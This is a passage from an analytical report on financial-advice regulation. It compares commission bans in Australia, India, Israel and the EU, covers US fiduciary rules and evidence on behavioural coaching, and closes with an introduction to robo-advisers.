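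The number of advisers in Australia fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to fewer than 16,000 five years later. The ban on new commissions is unlikely to be the main reason, because it was already more than five years old at the end of 2018. The big banks were selling or closing their advice businesses after the royal commission, and new rules required advisers to pass an exam and hold a degree-level qualification. In industry surveys, the typical ongoing fee was roughly A$4,000 a year in 2024, well above its level before the decline.

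Since 2021, Australian advisers have also needed each client's written consent every year to keep charging an ongoing fee. This requirement is close to the annual bill suggested earlier as a test of British demand. Clients who renew at A$4,000 have decided to pay, though the fee also covers help with tax and pensions.

In reforms still under way in 2026, the government plans to let pension funds give their members more help and to create a new class of adviser for simpler questions. Like targeted support in Britain, this would shift some advice to companies that sell the products.

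### India

In 2009 India's securities regulator banned the entry charge on mutual funds, which was typically 2.25% of the sum invested. Fund companies had used the money to pay brokers.

Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impact of Regulating Commissions*, compared Indian funds that had charged the most before the ban with funds that had charged little. If the ban had cut brokers' pay, brokers should have lost interest in the funds that had charged the most, but the study found no evidence that the ban reduced the money flowing into them. They argue that the most plausible reason is that fund companies kept paying brokers substantial commissions out of other revenue. Most investors therefore probably never had to pay for advice, so the stable flows don't show that they were willing to pay for it.

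Later rules were harder to avoid. The industry association limited upfront commission in 2015, and the regulator banned it in 2018, leaving only trail commission. Sandhu and Guha Deb (2023), in *Do changes in distributors' incentive structure drive mutual fund flows?*, followed the 198 largest distributors from 2013 to 2020. After the changes, these distributors brought less money into mutual funds and more into portfolio management services, which are individually managed accounts for wealthier investors and paid distributors a higher upfront commission.

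Sandhu and Guha Deb believe the two shifts are connected. The rules applied to every distributor, so other events in those years may have contributed. But Indian insurance agents had behaved similarly when they had to disclose their commission on one kind of policy.

Fee-only advice remains rare in India. The country has roughly a thousand registered investment advisers, who must charge their clients directly, for a population of more than 1.4 billion. Inderst and Ottaviani's models predict this if most clients are naive and can still get advice that seems free. But registration is burdensome, so a shortage of advisers may be part of the reason.

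### Israel

Bank employees sell about 97% of Israeli mutual fund shares, and the law forbids banks from paying them according to their sales. The fund company pays the bank a yearly commission at a rate set by the government, which changed the rates in May 2013:

| Type of fund | Yearly commission before | Yearly commission after |
|---|---|---|
| Active share funds | 0.8% | 0.35% |
| Active mixed funds | 0.4% | 0.35% |
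| Active bond funds | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Active money market funds | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| Index funds | nothing | nothing |

Sokolinski (2023), in *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice*, used the uneven cuts as a natural experiment. Only active share funds had a large cut, so he compared them with all the other funds before and after the reform. After he adjusted for size, past returns and other differences, the two groups' fees and inflows had followed similar paths until May 2013, so a sudden divergence after that date was probably due to the reform.

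Fees on active share funds fell by about 0.41 percentage points relative to the other funds, which was nearly the whole difference between the two groups' commission cuts. Competition apparently forced fund companies to pass the money on rather than keep it. For an investor with 100,000 shekels in an active share fund, the relative fall was worth about 410 shekels a year.

Investors responded to the lower price by putting more money into active share funds. Before the reform, the average active share fund took in new money worth 4.3% of its assets each month. Afterwards its inflow rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to other funds. Active share funds grew from nearly 5% of the market to 7% in two years. No other type of fund had a net outflow because of the reform, so most of the money probably came from outside the fund industry, such as from bank deposits or individual shares.

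Israeli banks had warned that the commission cuts would cost them 120 million shekels in revenue. They needed 2.3 times the assets in active share funds to earn as much from those funds as before. But Sokolinski finds that total commission income rose because the funds grew so much.

Sokolinski thinks it unlikely that the banks promoted the funds harder to make up for the lower commission rate, because individual advisers earned nothing from extra sales and funds that paid the same commission after the reform had different increases in inflows. The inflows were also 35% larger for funds whose investors were more sensitive to price. The inflows continued for months, whereas a response to news coverage would probably have faded sooner.

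The reform's success is little evidence of whether clients received candid advice, because Sokolinski measured what investors bought rather than what advisers told them. The banks still earned nothing from index funds, so some conflict of interest remained, and the extra money went into the most expensive type of fund. Over the whole period, active share funds charged an average of 2.38% a year and index funds of all kinds charged 0.18%.

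Israeli clients also never received a bill for advice. Their funds became cheaper and the advice still appeared free, whereas Dutch clients had to pay a new fee alongside their cheaper funds. Sokolinski cautions against generalising from a modest cut in commissions in a market where the government sets them and banks make almost all the sales.

### Two studies that compare countries

Researchers who compare whole countries disagree about whether bans help investors. In a university working paper, Sebastian and colleagues used data from 38 countries between 1997 and 2020. They estimate that a ban raises the yearly return on households' invested wealth by 1.7 percentage points, or 1.2 after adjusting for differences such as education. For European countries, the estimates are about 2.1 and 1.7 points. They find no significant effect on saving.

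An effect this large is hard to believe. In the example from the EU's securities regulator, the commission was €64 on €10,000, or 0.64% a year. Even if every investment carried that commission and clients paid no fee in its place, abolishing it would add only 0.64 percentage points a year. The rest would have to come from much better investment choices, even though the total includes pension funds and shares that no adviser recommended.

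Some of the dates are also doubtful. Sebastian and colleagues date Australia's ban to 2019, six years after commission on new investments ended. They count Norway from 2007, when independent brokers lost commission on life and pension insurance. If the dates are wrong, the comparison attributes what happened in ordinary years to the bans.

*Effects of Bans on Inducements Revisited*, by the German fund industry association BVI, reaches the opposite conclusion. BVI opposes bans, so it has an interest in the result. It analysed 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2023 and estimated that the British and Dutch bans raised returns by a negligible 0.04 percentage points a quarter, with a margin of error of about one point in either direction. The gain that Sebastian and colleagues report, 1.7 points a year, is implausibly large, but it equals only about 0.4 points a quarter, so BVI's data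 cannot rule it out.

BVI's other finding is statistically stronger. After the bans, households put €84 less per person into funds each quarter than the model predicts they would have without them. Including the Danish and Finnish bans on commission for independent brokers reduces the figure to €53.

The main comparison includes only two countries, however, so anything else that changed in Britain or the Netherlands at about the same time can look like an effect of the ban. Britain began automatically enrolling employees in workplace pensions in October 2012, three months before its ban. BVI counts pension contracts separately from funds, so savers who put money into a pension instead of a fund would appear to have invested less.

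Comparisons of fund prices can mislead too. A fund that charges 1.5%, including 0.5% for the adviser, looks more expensive than one that charges 1%. But if the client of the second fund also pays her adviser 0.8% separately, she pays 1.8% in total. Trade bodies that oppose bans often make this point. Their arithmetic is right, but it does not show which client got better advice.

### The European Union's attempt at a partial ban

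The European Commission considered a complete ban on commission but dropped the idea for fear of disrupting the market. In May 2023, as part of its Retail Investment Strategy, it proposed a ban limited to execution-only sales. This would have stopped customers paying for advice they did not receive, but it would not have addressed the conflict of interest in advised sales.

Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the partial ban from their versions of the legislation in 2024, according to the Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*. German banks welcomed its removal, cash-online's *EU-Kleinanlegerstrategie finalisiert* (2026) reports.

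On 18 December 2025 negotiators agreed on a test for commissions instead. Commissions could be acceptable if they improved the service and firms limited the conflict of interest, according to the European Parliament's *Deal On New Measures To Boost Citizens’ Investments In Financial Markets* (2025). Linklaters reports that the agreed text also let each country impose its own ban.

The Parliament then unexpectedly rejected the directive on 12 November 2026, by 300 votes to 286 with 23 abstentions, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026). dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* quotes opponents with different reasons. The Social Democrat René Repasi complained that the package lacked a commission ban, while the conservative Markus Ferber objected to new layers of regulation. The European fund industry's association had also urged MEPs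 to vote against the directive.

Members can still propose amendments to the directive before another vote, according to William Fry's *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026). As of late November 2026, the EU had settled on neither a ban nor the new test, and countries such as the Netherlands kept their own rules.

### Conflict removed, conflict rerouted, advice abandoned

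The Netherlands came closest to removing the conflict of interest, because its ban covered most products that an adviser might use as substitutes and the AFM punished at least one firm for breaking the ban. Australia's ban took full effect more slowly, since the old commissions lasted until 2021. In both countries, percentage fees still give advisers a reason to gather assets. Israel reduced the conflict, since its banks now earn the same from active share funds as from mixed funds, but they still earn nothing from index funds.

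India is the clearest case of a conflict of interest that persisted in another form after a ban. Its regulator first banned the charge that funded commissions, but companies could still fund them from other sources. When it later restricted upfront commissions, distributors could still earn them by selling another product. A ban seems to work only if it covers both the payments themselves and the products advisers could easily sell instead.

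Evidence that clients abandoned advice is weaker than either side of the European debate suggests. Australia lost over 40% of its advisers, but mostly for reasons other than the ban, and those who remained raised their prices, which suggests that supply fell faster than demand. BVI's figures show that less money went into funds, but they don't measure how many people took advice. Some Dutch clients probably stopped paying for advice, including people who had been charged for it without ever using it. Their departure does not make advice less candid, and it makes the fees paid by the remaining clients a better measure of what clients want.

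## Fiduciary duty and fee-only advice in the United States

The United States has never imposed a general ban on investment commissions. Its regulators have instead argued about which advisers should owe their clients a fiduciary duty. An adviser under this duty can sometimes still take a commission, but must be able to defend the recommendation as in the client's interest.

### Brokers and registered investment advisers

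Federal law treats selling investments and advising on them as separate businesses. Brokers carry out trades and recommend products, usually for a commission. Registered investment advisers charge for the advice itself, and courts have interpreted the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as making them fiduciaries. Many people hold both registrations, so the same person can be a client's broker for one account and fiduciary for another.

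When the Boston auditors made their visits, brokers only had to recommend suitable products. Since June 2020 they have had to follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary client, the broker must act in the client's best interest at that moment and not put their own interest first. The broker must also disclose fees and conflicts of interest, and weigh the product's cost against reasonably available alternatives. The firm must have procedures for reducing its salespeople's conflicts and may not run time-limited sales contests for particular products.

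| | Broker | Registered investment adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Usual payment | Commission | Percentage of assets |
| Duty | Best interest when making a recommendation | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship |
| Watching the account afterwards | Only if the broker agrees to | As far as the agreed service requires |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose and reduce | Remove, or disclose fully so that the client can consent |

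Neither fiduciary duty nor Regulation Best Interest requires recommending the cheapest fund, because cost is one of several considerations. Regulation Best Interest covers only securities, which excludes some annuities (insurance contracts that turn savings into an income). States regulate the sale of those annuities.

### The Labor Department's rules of 2016 and 2024

Retirement accounts have an additional regulator, the Labor Department. Under a 1974 law known as ERISA, the department decides who counts as a fiduciary when advising on workplace pensions, and its definition also applies to individual retirement accounts. A fiduciary under these rules generally cannot accept commissions without an exemption.

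The Labor Department's 1975 test for fiduciary advice has five parts. The advice must concern investments, be given regularly, rest on a mutual understanding, serve as a primary basis for the client's decisions, and be tailored to her needs. The regularity requirement excludes a lot of advice. For example, when a worker retires or changes jobs, a salesperson may suggest a rollover, which means moving her savings from her employer's plan to an individual account. She might do this only once in her life, in which case the advice isn't regular and the test doesn't cover it.

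The 2016 rule dropped the requirement that advice be given regularly. Brokers could keep earning commission on individual retirement accounts if they signed a contract, which clients could enforce in court, promising to act in the clients' best interest. Parts of the rule applied from June 2017, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in March 2018 by a vote of two to one. The majority held that Congress had used "fiduciary" to mean a relationship of trust and confidence, and that an ordinary sale does not create one.

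The 2024 rule would have applied the highest standard of care to one-time rollovers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). It never took effect because two Texas courts suspended it in July 2024 after insurers and other industry groups sued, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). The Trump administration stopped defending the rule in November 2025, and the courts vacated it on 12 and 17 March 2026. The US Department of Labor restored the 1975 test the next day.

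That test was still in force in late 2026. The department had no current plans for a replacement, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). A rule it proposed in November covers a separate matter, how the people who run pension plans choose investments (National Law Review, *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*).

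Some protection for rollovers survives. Antonakakis (2026), in *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, explains that firms relying on a 2020 exemption must still analyse whether a rollover is in the client's best interest and give her the specific reasons in writing. But Groom Law Group notes that the Department of Labor withdrew its 2020 view that a first rollover recommendation could count as the start of regular advice. A salesperson who has never met the client before and does not plan to advise her again is probably outside the fiduciary test.

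### The case for a stricter duty and the case against

Supporters of a wider duty can point out that the 1975 test exempts the advice that matters most. A rollover may involve everything a worker has saved in thirty years, and she gets no practice at judging one. Because advice is a credence good, she may never find out that it was poor. Disclosure helps only if she understands it, and she may already trust the adviser who gave it to her by the time she reads it. Knut Rostad of the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard, quoted in The Daily Upside's *Bye-Bye, Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule. Here's What Comes Next*, expects the 2026 rulings to let most brokers continue as before without worrying about liability.

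Opponents make a legal argument, which won in 2018, and an economic one. The economic argument, also made in Britain, is that the cost of legal liability will lead firms to drop small clients. The annual fee that usually replaces commission can also cost a small investor more. If she puts $20,000 into a fund for twenty years, a 5% commission followed by 0.25% a year comes to $2,000, ignoring growth, whereas a fee of 1% a year comes to $4,000. Commission may be the better deal for someone who buys once and rarely needs to talk to an adviser.

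The trade association Finseca (2026) cites a Deloitte study that found more than 10 million accounts, holding about $900 billion, lost access to professional guidance because of the 2016 rule. The average account held about $90,000, so not all of them were small. However, a trade body for brokers commissioned the study, which counted accounts at firms that withdrew or limited advice paid for by commission. Some of those clients could still have paid a fee for advice. The figure also doesn't show what the clients did next, and the economic argument depends on that.

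### Annuity sales under a stricter duty

The best evidence on whether the duty improves advice comes from annuities. Courts in only some states hold that brokers owe clients a fiduciary duty under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this variation to study sales of deferred annuities, which people buy during their working lives to draw on later. It compares individual transactions in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where savers are likely to be similar. Registered investment advisers owe the duty on both sides, so their sales provide a check for other differences between the states.

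The duty added 0.25 percentage points a year to the risk-adjusted return on the annuities clients bought. On $100,000, that is about $250 in the first year. If the annuity would otherwise have returned 4%, the client would have roughly $3,600 more after ten years. An earlier draft of the paper also reports that sales volume did not fall.

A duty could produce this result by driving sellers out or by changing what they sell. Training, record-keeping and legal cover are fixed costs, which push out firms that do too little business, whether their advice is good or bad. But the threat of being sued over a poor recommendation falls mainly on firms that make poor recommendations. Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled firms' decisions to enter the market and the advice they give, and found both effects. The duty drove some sellers out, but it also improved the advice of those who stayed, and clients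 bought about as much as before. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved advice again, but that result depends on the model because no state has tried such strict rules.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the funds they hold. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed its 2016 fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, and sales became more sensitive to expenses.

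The rule was never fully in force, so firms must have changed what they sold largely because they expected it. This comparison over time is weaker than the one across state borders, because anything else that reduced sales of expensive annuities in those years could account for part of the fall. Some clients switched to cheaper annuities, but others may have bought nothing, and the 52% figure does not separate the two groups.

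In both cases, clients could get better advice without asking for it or even knowing that the law had changed. The studies show that legal liability can improve what sellers recommend. This is useful to a regulator, but it is little evidence that clients would pay for candour.

### What people chose without a broker

The industry replies that even conflicted advice is better than none. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, tested this in a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. New members chose among several companies to manage their savings. One company provided brokers who met members in person and recommended funds. From late 2007, new members could no longer choose that company.

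The members who had used brokers tended to have less financial experience. They paid broker fees averaging 0.90% a year and put more money into funds that paid brokers more. To estimate what these members would have done without a broker, Chalmers and Reuter used members' characteristics to predict who would have wanted one, then looked at what similar people chose after the brokers had gone. Many chose target-date funds, which hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift to safer investments as the saver's retirement approaches. The use of these funds increased most among those most likely to have wanted a broker.

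Brokers' clients were worse off with conflicted advice than they would have been with no advice. They took about as much risk as they would have in target-date funds but earned significantly lower returns, partly because of the fees.

It would have been at least as good as leaving the money in cash. The table shows the value of $100,000 over twenty years, assuming a mixed portfolio returns 5% a year before the broker's fee and cash returns 2%.

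| What the saver does | Yearly return | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a target-date fund alone | 5% | $265,000 |
| Buys a similar portfolio through a broker, at 0.90% a year | 4.1% | $223,000 |
| Leaves the money in cash | 2% | $149,000 |

On these assumptions the broker costs the first kind of saver $42,000 and earns the third kind $74,000. Both sides of the American debate could therefore be right about different people. The Oregon study's subjects already belonged to a pension plan that offered a reasonable ready-made fund, so the study cannot show whether brokers persuade people to start saving. A self-employed plumber with $50,000 in a bank account has neither a plan nor such a fund, and he may be the client the industry has in mind.

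Boehm's findings on retirees choosing annuities are more favourable to the industry. A ban would force some retirees to decide without advice. It would also raise annuity prices by worsening adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to live longest to be keenest to buy an income for life. These costs roughly cancel the gain from ending distorted advice. However, a ban is less targeted than a fiduciary duty, and volume held up in the annuity sales that Bhattacharya and colleagues studied.

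The Oregon result also suggests that inexperienced savers wanted somebody to make the choice for them, and that many found a fund that did so without any conversation an acceptable substitute for a broker. If they had valued brokers mainly for honest criticism of their plans, a target-date fund would have been a poor replacement.

### Growth in fee-only and fee-based advice

Financial advice in the United States has been moving towards advisers with a fiduciary duty. The number of investment advisory firms registered with the SEC rose from about 10,900 in 2014 to nearly 16,000 in 2024, while the number of brokerage firms fell from about 4,100 to about 3,300. Most of the growth in advisory firms has possible explanations other than clients choosing candour.

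Advisers have their own financial reason to prefer fees to commissions. A 5% commission on $200,000 brings in $10,000 once, while a 1% annual fee brings in $2,000 every year and grows with the market. Brokers who re-register as investment advisers usually try to take their clients with them, and a client who follows an adviser she already trusts has not necessarily chosen a new legal standard. Many clients don't know that the two professions have different standards. A 2008 RAND Corporation survey of American investors for the SEC found widespread confusion about how brokers and investment advisers differed, even among people who employed one.

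Unlike a fee-only adviser, a "fee-based" adviser can earn commission as well as fees, often by selling insurance or acting as a broker for some accounts, and the similar labels add to the confusion. Much of the shift away from commission has been towards fee-based advice, and far less of it towards fee-only advice. NAPFA, the main association of fee-only planners, has between 4,000 and 5,000 members, in a country with roughly 300,000 financial advisers. Many fee-only advisers don't belong to it, so their true share is higher than the 1% or 2% that these numbers imply, but they are still a minority.

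Most fee-only advisers charge a percentage of assets, so they face the same conflict over a rollover as over the mortgage repayment in the earlier example. If a client asks whether to move $300,000 out of a low-cost workplace plan, an adviser who charges 1% earns $3,000 a year only if she moves it. The adviser is a fiduciary and has no commission to disclose, but stands to lose more by advising her to leave the money where it is than many brokers would by advising against a single sale.

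The number of clients who pay an hourly or flat fee and return after hearing something unwelcome would be better evidence of demand for candour than the number of registered firms, but it cannot be worked out from counts of firms.

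## Behavioural coaching as the service clients pay for

Many advisers who charge a percentage of assets now claim to earn their fee through what the industry calls behavioural coaching, which means stopping clients from selling in a crash or buying whatever has just gone up. They no longer promise to beat the market. A client who rings in a panic and is told to do nothing is getting candid advice when she least wants it. If clients knowingly pay for this, there is a market for at least one kind of candour.

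### Vanguard's estimate

The best-known estimate of coaching's value comes from Vanguard, an American fund company that promotes its funds to advisers. In *Putting a value on your value*, Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues (2019) told advisers that good practice could add about 3 percentage points to clients' net returns. They credited 1.5 of these to behavioural coaching, more than to cheaper funds, rebalancing or any kind of tax planning.

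The 1.5-point figure comes from a study of 58,168 retirement accounts at Vanguard whose owners made their own decisions. The study compared the accounts' returns over the five years to the end of 2012 with those of suitable target-date funds. Accounts whose owners had moved money between funds at least once trailed by 1.50 points on average, while the others trailed by 0.19 points.

None of these investors used an adviser for the account. Kinniry and colleagues assumed that a target-date fund offered some of the structure and guidance an adviser might have provided. The comparison therefore supports buying a target-date fund at least as strongly as it supports hiring an adviser, and the fund costs much less.

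The figure is also too high by its own reasoning. An adviser who prevented every switch would have brought the switchers up to the level of the people who left their accounts alone, a gain of 1.31 points. But some switchers may have moved to safer funds because they had lost a job or were about to retire, and a good adviser might have recommended the move.

Vanguard has since changed both the figure and the evidence for it, in an American edition (Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues, 2022) and a British one, *Quantifying Adviser's Alpha in the UK* (Kinniry, Jaconetti and colleagues, 2025).

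| Edition | Claimed gain from coaching | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 1.5 points | Self-directed retirement accounts, 2008 to 2012 |
| United States, 2022 | 0 to more than 2 points | Gap between funds' returns and investors' returns |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 0 to more than 2 points | A hypothetical investor who sold in March 2020 |

A range that starts at zero is more realistic than a single number, but almost no result could contradict it. The claimed total stayed at about 3% throughout. Another Vanguard table gives the same 1.5 points for coaching in Britain, the United States and Australia, although its figures for fund costs differ by country. It seems unlikely that Vanguard measured coaching separately in each.

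The hypothetical British investor started 2019 with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, moved to cash at the bottom of the market in March 2020 and bought back in July, after prices had recovered. By the start of 2025 she had made 37%, compared with the 62% she would have made by doing nothing. If she had started with £100,000, an adviser who talked her out of selling would have saved her £25,000. The average ongoing fee of 0.8% comes to about £4,800 over those six years, ignoring growth. Advisers who offered only coaching would therefore have had to prevent this mistake for about one client in five to save their clients as much as they charged them. Kinniry and colleagues call their example extreme.

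They also warn that the gains from good advice come irregularly and that advisers should not present them as annual. But in InvestmentNews' *Financial advisers can add 3 percentage points to client portfolios*, Vanguard executive Buckley values coaching at 1.5 points "a year", and Kinniry explains that advisers can use the numbers as talking points with clients. A Morningstar report on what investors value also cites Vanguard's research, and InvestmentNews' *Morningstar study says advisory clients are stuck on investment performance* describes the benefit as "at least" 1.5 points. When other firms repeat a single estimate, readers can mistake it for several.

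Vanguard chose the accounts, the benchmark and the period for the estimate, and it wants the goodwill of the advisers whose services it was valuing. That commercial interest does not make the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to prefer evidence gathered by someone other than Vanguard. Vanguard's *Assessing the value of advice* classes the approach as normative or simulation-based, meaning that it models what good advice ought to achieve. Evidence from actual clients is needed to show whether advisers achieve it.

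### From a return gap to an adviser's benefit

The evidence in the 2022 edition is a comparison that Morningstar also publishes every year. A fund's reported return assumes that an investor put in a lump sum at the start and left it there. The investor return gives more weight to periods when investors had more money in the fund, as Morningstar's *US Mind the Gap 2026* (2026) explains. Over the ten years to the end of 2025, American share funds earned 9.9% a year and the average dollar invested in them earned 8.7%, according to Morningstar's *Are you sabotaging your ETF returns*. The difference is about £1,200 a year on £100,000, but it doesn't establish that a good adviser could save a client that much.

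Suppose a fund returns 20% in one year and 5% in the next, an average of about 12.2% a year. A saver puts in £10,000 at the start and another £10,000 after the good first year, and ends with £23,100. Her investor return is 10% a year, because that is the single rate at which her two deposits would have grown to £23,100. An adviser could claim that stopping her from chasing returns would have been worth the difference of 2.2 percentage points a year.

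However, if every comparable fund also returned 5% in the second year, she lost nothing by adding the money when she did. An adviser who persuaded her to leave it in a current account paying no interest would have cost her £500. The gap exists because she had less money invested during the good year, and if the second £10,000 came from that year's salary, no adviser could have changed this. Her timing would have hurt her if the fund had then done worse than the alternatives, for example by falling 10% while they rose 5%.

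Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in American data in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*. They estimate that bad timing cost investors about 0.10 percentage points a year, out of a reported gap of 1.2. That is £100 a year on £100,000, compared with an average British advice fee of £800. Riley, one of the researchers, cautions in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026) that some individuals may still lose a lot. An average over all fund investors can hide these losses, because the money some people put in partly offsets what others withdraw in a panic.

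There is a simpler objection to treating the gap as the cost of having no adviser. Kinniry and colleagues state in the same 2022 edition that the overwhelming majority of mutual fund money is advised. If so, the gap mostly reflects the results of people who already had advisers.

Such gaps are also unstable. The research firm DALBAR (2026) compares the average share investor's return with that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The gap was 8.48 percentage points in 2024 and 0.72 in 2025. Neither investors' self-control nor advisers' ability to improve it is likely to have changed that much in a year.

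### Advised trades at a Swiss bank

In *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases*, Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2017) studied real advisers at a large Swiss retail bank. The bank had recorded each contact between clients and advisers, including who initiated it. The researchers used these records to classify every share trade as advised or independent, then compared each client's advised trades with that client's independent ones. Earlier studies had compared whole portfolios, which can make good advice look bad if less skilled investors are more likely to seek it and also keep trading on their own.

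The advisers reduced some mistakes. Their clients diversified more, relied less on local companies, and became more willing to sell shares that had lost money. Clients followed this last piece of advice even though it was probably unwelcome, since selling at a loss means admitting a mistake. But advised trades performed significantly worse than the same clients' independent trades, and the improvements in behaviour did not make up for this. Trades made after the adviser initiated contact did especially badly.

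The bank's profits help to explain why. Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Financial Advice and Bank Profits* that the bank earned most from its own funds, structured products (packaged investments whose payoff follows a formula) and large trades, and that its advisers recommended exactly these.

These results are a poor test of crash coaching, however, because a panic sale that an adviser prevents leaves no trade for the researchers to record. The researchers did show that an adviser can correct several of a client's biases and still leave her worse off.

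### Advised clients in falling markets

The best evidence would come from comparing advised and unadvised investors with similar portfolios during the market falls of 2008, 2020 and 2025. Vanguard has some figures for the first two, but they don't include that comparison. Its data on retirement accounts cover the 2008 crash, but all of those accounts were self-directed. The 2022 edition reports that the gap between fund and investor returns widened in 2020, and presents this as a reason for coaching. Because most fund money was advised, the wider gap could equally be a sign that coaching failed.

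The 2025 British edition is more optimistic. Kinniry and colleagues observe that the proportion of fund money held in shares has been remarkably stable over the past seven to ten years, despite two bear markets, whereas investors used to hold the most shares at market peaks and the fewest at the bottom. They suggest that advisers helped clients stick to their plans. They also mention the spread of products that rebalance automatically, which would keep the overall proportion steady without advisers having to persuade anyone.

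Fears of a trade war led investors to withdraw a net $9.54 billion from US share funds in the week to 5 March 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors continue to shine as 'emotional circuit breakers,' Vanguard says* (2025). This figure combines people with and without advisers.

Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because clients choose whether to hire an adviser. Suppose that 2% of advised investors and 5% of unadvised investors sell everything in a crash. The advisers appear to have prevented three sales per hundred clients. But people who hire advisers may already be calmer or check their accounts less often. If only 3% of them would have sold without an adviser, the advisers prevented one sale per hundred. The comparison could also understate the advisers' effect. In "Money Doctors", anxious people are the ones who need an adviser. If 8% of the advised investors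 would have sold on their own, the advisers prevented six sales per hundred.

A large advice firm could settle this for its own clients by having advisers call a randomly chosen half of them in the first week of a market fall. It would be cheaper to look back at clients whose adviser happened to be on leave when the market dropped.

### What clients say they value

Clients rarely name restraint as something they want from an adviser. For Morningstar's *The Value of Advice*, 693 investors ranked 15 qualities. Morningstar's *The disconnect between investors and advisors* reports that they put maximising returns fourth, acting as a coach or mentor 13th, and help with staying in control of their emotions last. The 161 advisers in the survey, who were guessing what investors would say, put maximising returns 14th. Their ranking shows that they misread clients, but it is only indirect evidence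 of how highly they rate restraint themselves.

Investors show more support for coaching when asked in other ways. Morningstar later combined a ranking exercise with questions about willingness to pay and answers in investors' own words. ThinkAdvisor's *What Clients Really Want From Their Advisors, According to 4 Studies* (2024) reports that coaching again ranked low, but that investors seemed to value it in the other studies. Financial Planning reports that emotional reasons were prominent when more than 3,000 investors explained why they had hired, kept or left an adviser.

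Weber, Costa and Kim (2025), in *How to talk about the value of advice*, asked about 12,000 of Vanguard's advised customers why they get advice. Forced to choose one reason, 34% picked peace of mind, 17% investment returns and 2% coaching. But the questionnaire described coaching as help with staying focused and following through on financial tasks, and peace of mind as having a professional "watching my back". A client glad to have been talked out of selling might well have chosen peace of mind.

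People may also undervalue an adviser who restrains them because they don't expect to panic and find it unflattering to admit they need help with their emotions. They might appreciate the restraint only after a crash. Even so, few clients seem to hire an adviser mainly for this, so the fees they pay in calm years are weak evidence of demand for it.

### Contradiction bundled with reassurance

Clients may still be paying to be contradicted, as part of a wider service. Kinniry and colleagues advise building a strong relationship before a crisis, then reminding a frightened client of the plan she agreed to when she was calm. The adviser is then defending the client's own earlier judgment, which is easier for her to accept than being told that someone else knows better. Bennyhoff (2020), in *The Vanguard Advisor's Alpha guide to proactive behavioral coaching*, recommends "planning, proactivity,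 and positivity", so the client hears encouragement along with the refusal. On this view, ongoing fees like those in Britain partly pay for access to someone the client will believe in a crisis.

This is plausible, and it would mean that clients can pay for candour without asking for it. But telling a client to stay invested usually suits the adviser. If a typical British client cashes in her £250,000, the adviser loses £2,000 a year in fees. The adviser may therefore lose the whole fee by agreeing with her, while contradicting her only risks some goodwill. Advising her to use the money to repay her mortgage would be a harder test of candour, because the adviser would lose fees by saying so.

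The standard advice to stay invested is also sometimes wrong. A client who cannot bear losses may have had too much in shares from the start, and Kinniry and colleagues acknowledge that such clients may abandon their plans in a crash. A candid adviser would then admit that the original recommendation was a mistake, which is less reassuring than telling the client to stay invested.

Clients may also pay for reassurance from advisers who don't contradict them. Kinniry and colleagues told advisers in 2019 that clients probably value a call to ask how they are far more than one suggesting a change to the portfolio. Advice firms could use their records to test how much contradiction matters by comparing clients who asked to sell in March 2020. If those whose advisers talked them out of it stayed with the firm longer than those whose advisers placed the order, that would suggest candour at least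 helped firms keep clients.

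## Robo-advisers as a test of demand for low-conflict advice

A robo-adviser is a service that chooses and manages a portfolio by algorithm, with little or no human contact. It leaves out most of the coaching that human advisers say justifies their fees, and it costs much less. Betterment and Wealthfront, two American start-ups, have typically charged 0.25% of assets a year, or $125 on $50,000. A human adviser charging the British average of 0.8% for ongoing advice would cost $400. Robo-advisers also rely mostly on index funds, whose low fees leave little money for commission. If people go without advice because it is expensive or they distrust salespeople, robo-advisers should have attracted many of them.

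### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new customer of a robo-adviser answers online questions about her goals, how soon she will need the money and how much risk she can stand. The software assigns her to a risk category and proposes a mix of funds. Customers in the same category get the same strategy, as Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) explain in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*.

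The usual way to choose the mix of investments is mean-variance optimisation, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It requires estimates of each investment's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely the investments move together. It finds the mix with the highest expected return for each level of risk. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) reports that estimates from past prices are unreliable, so firms adjust them, usually by undisclosed methods.

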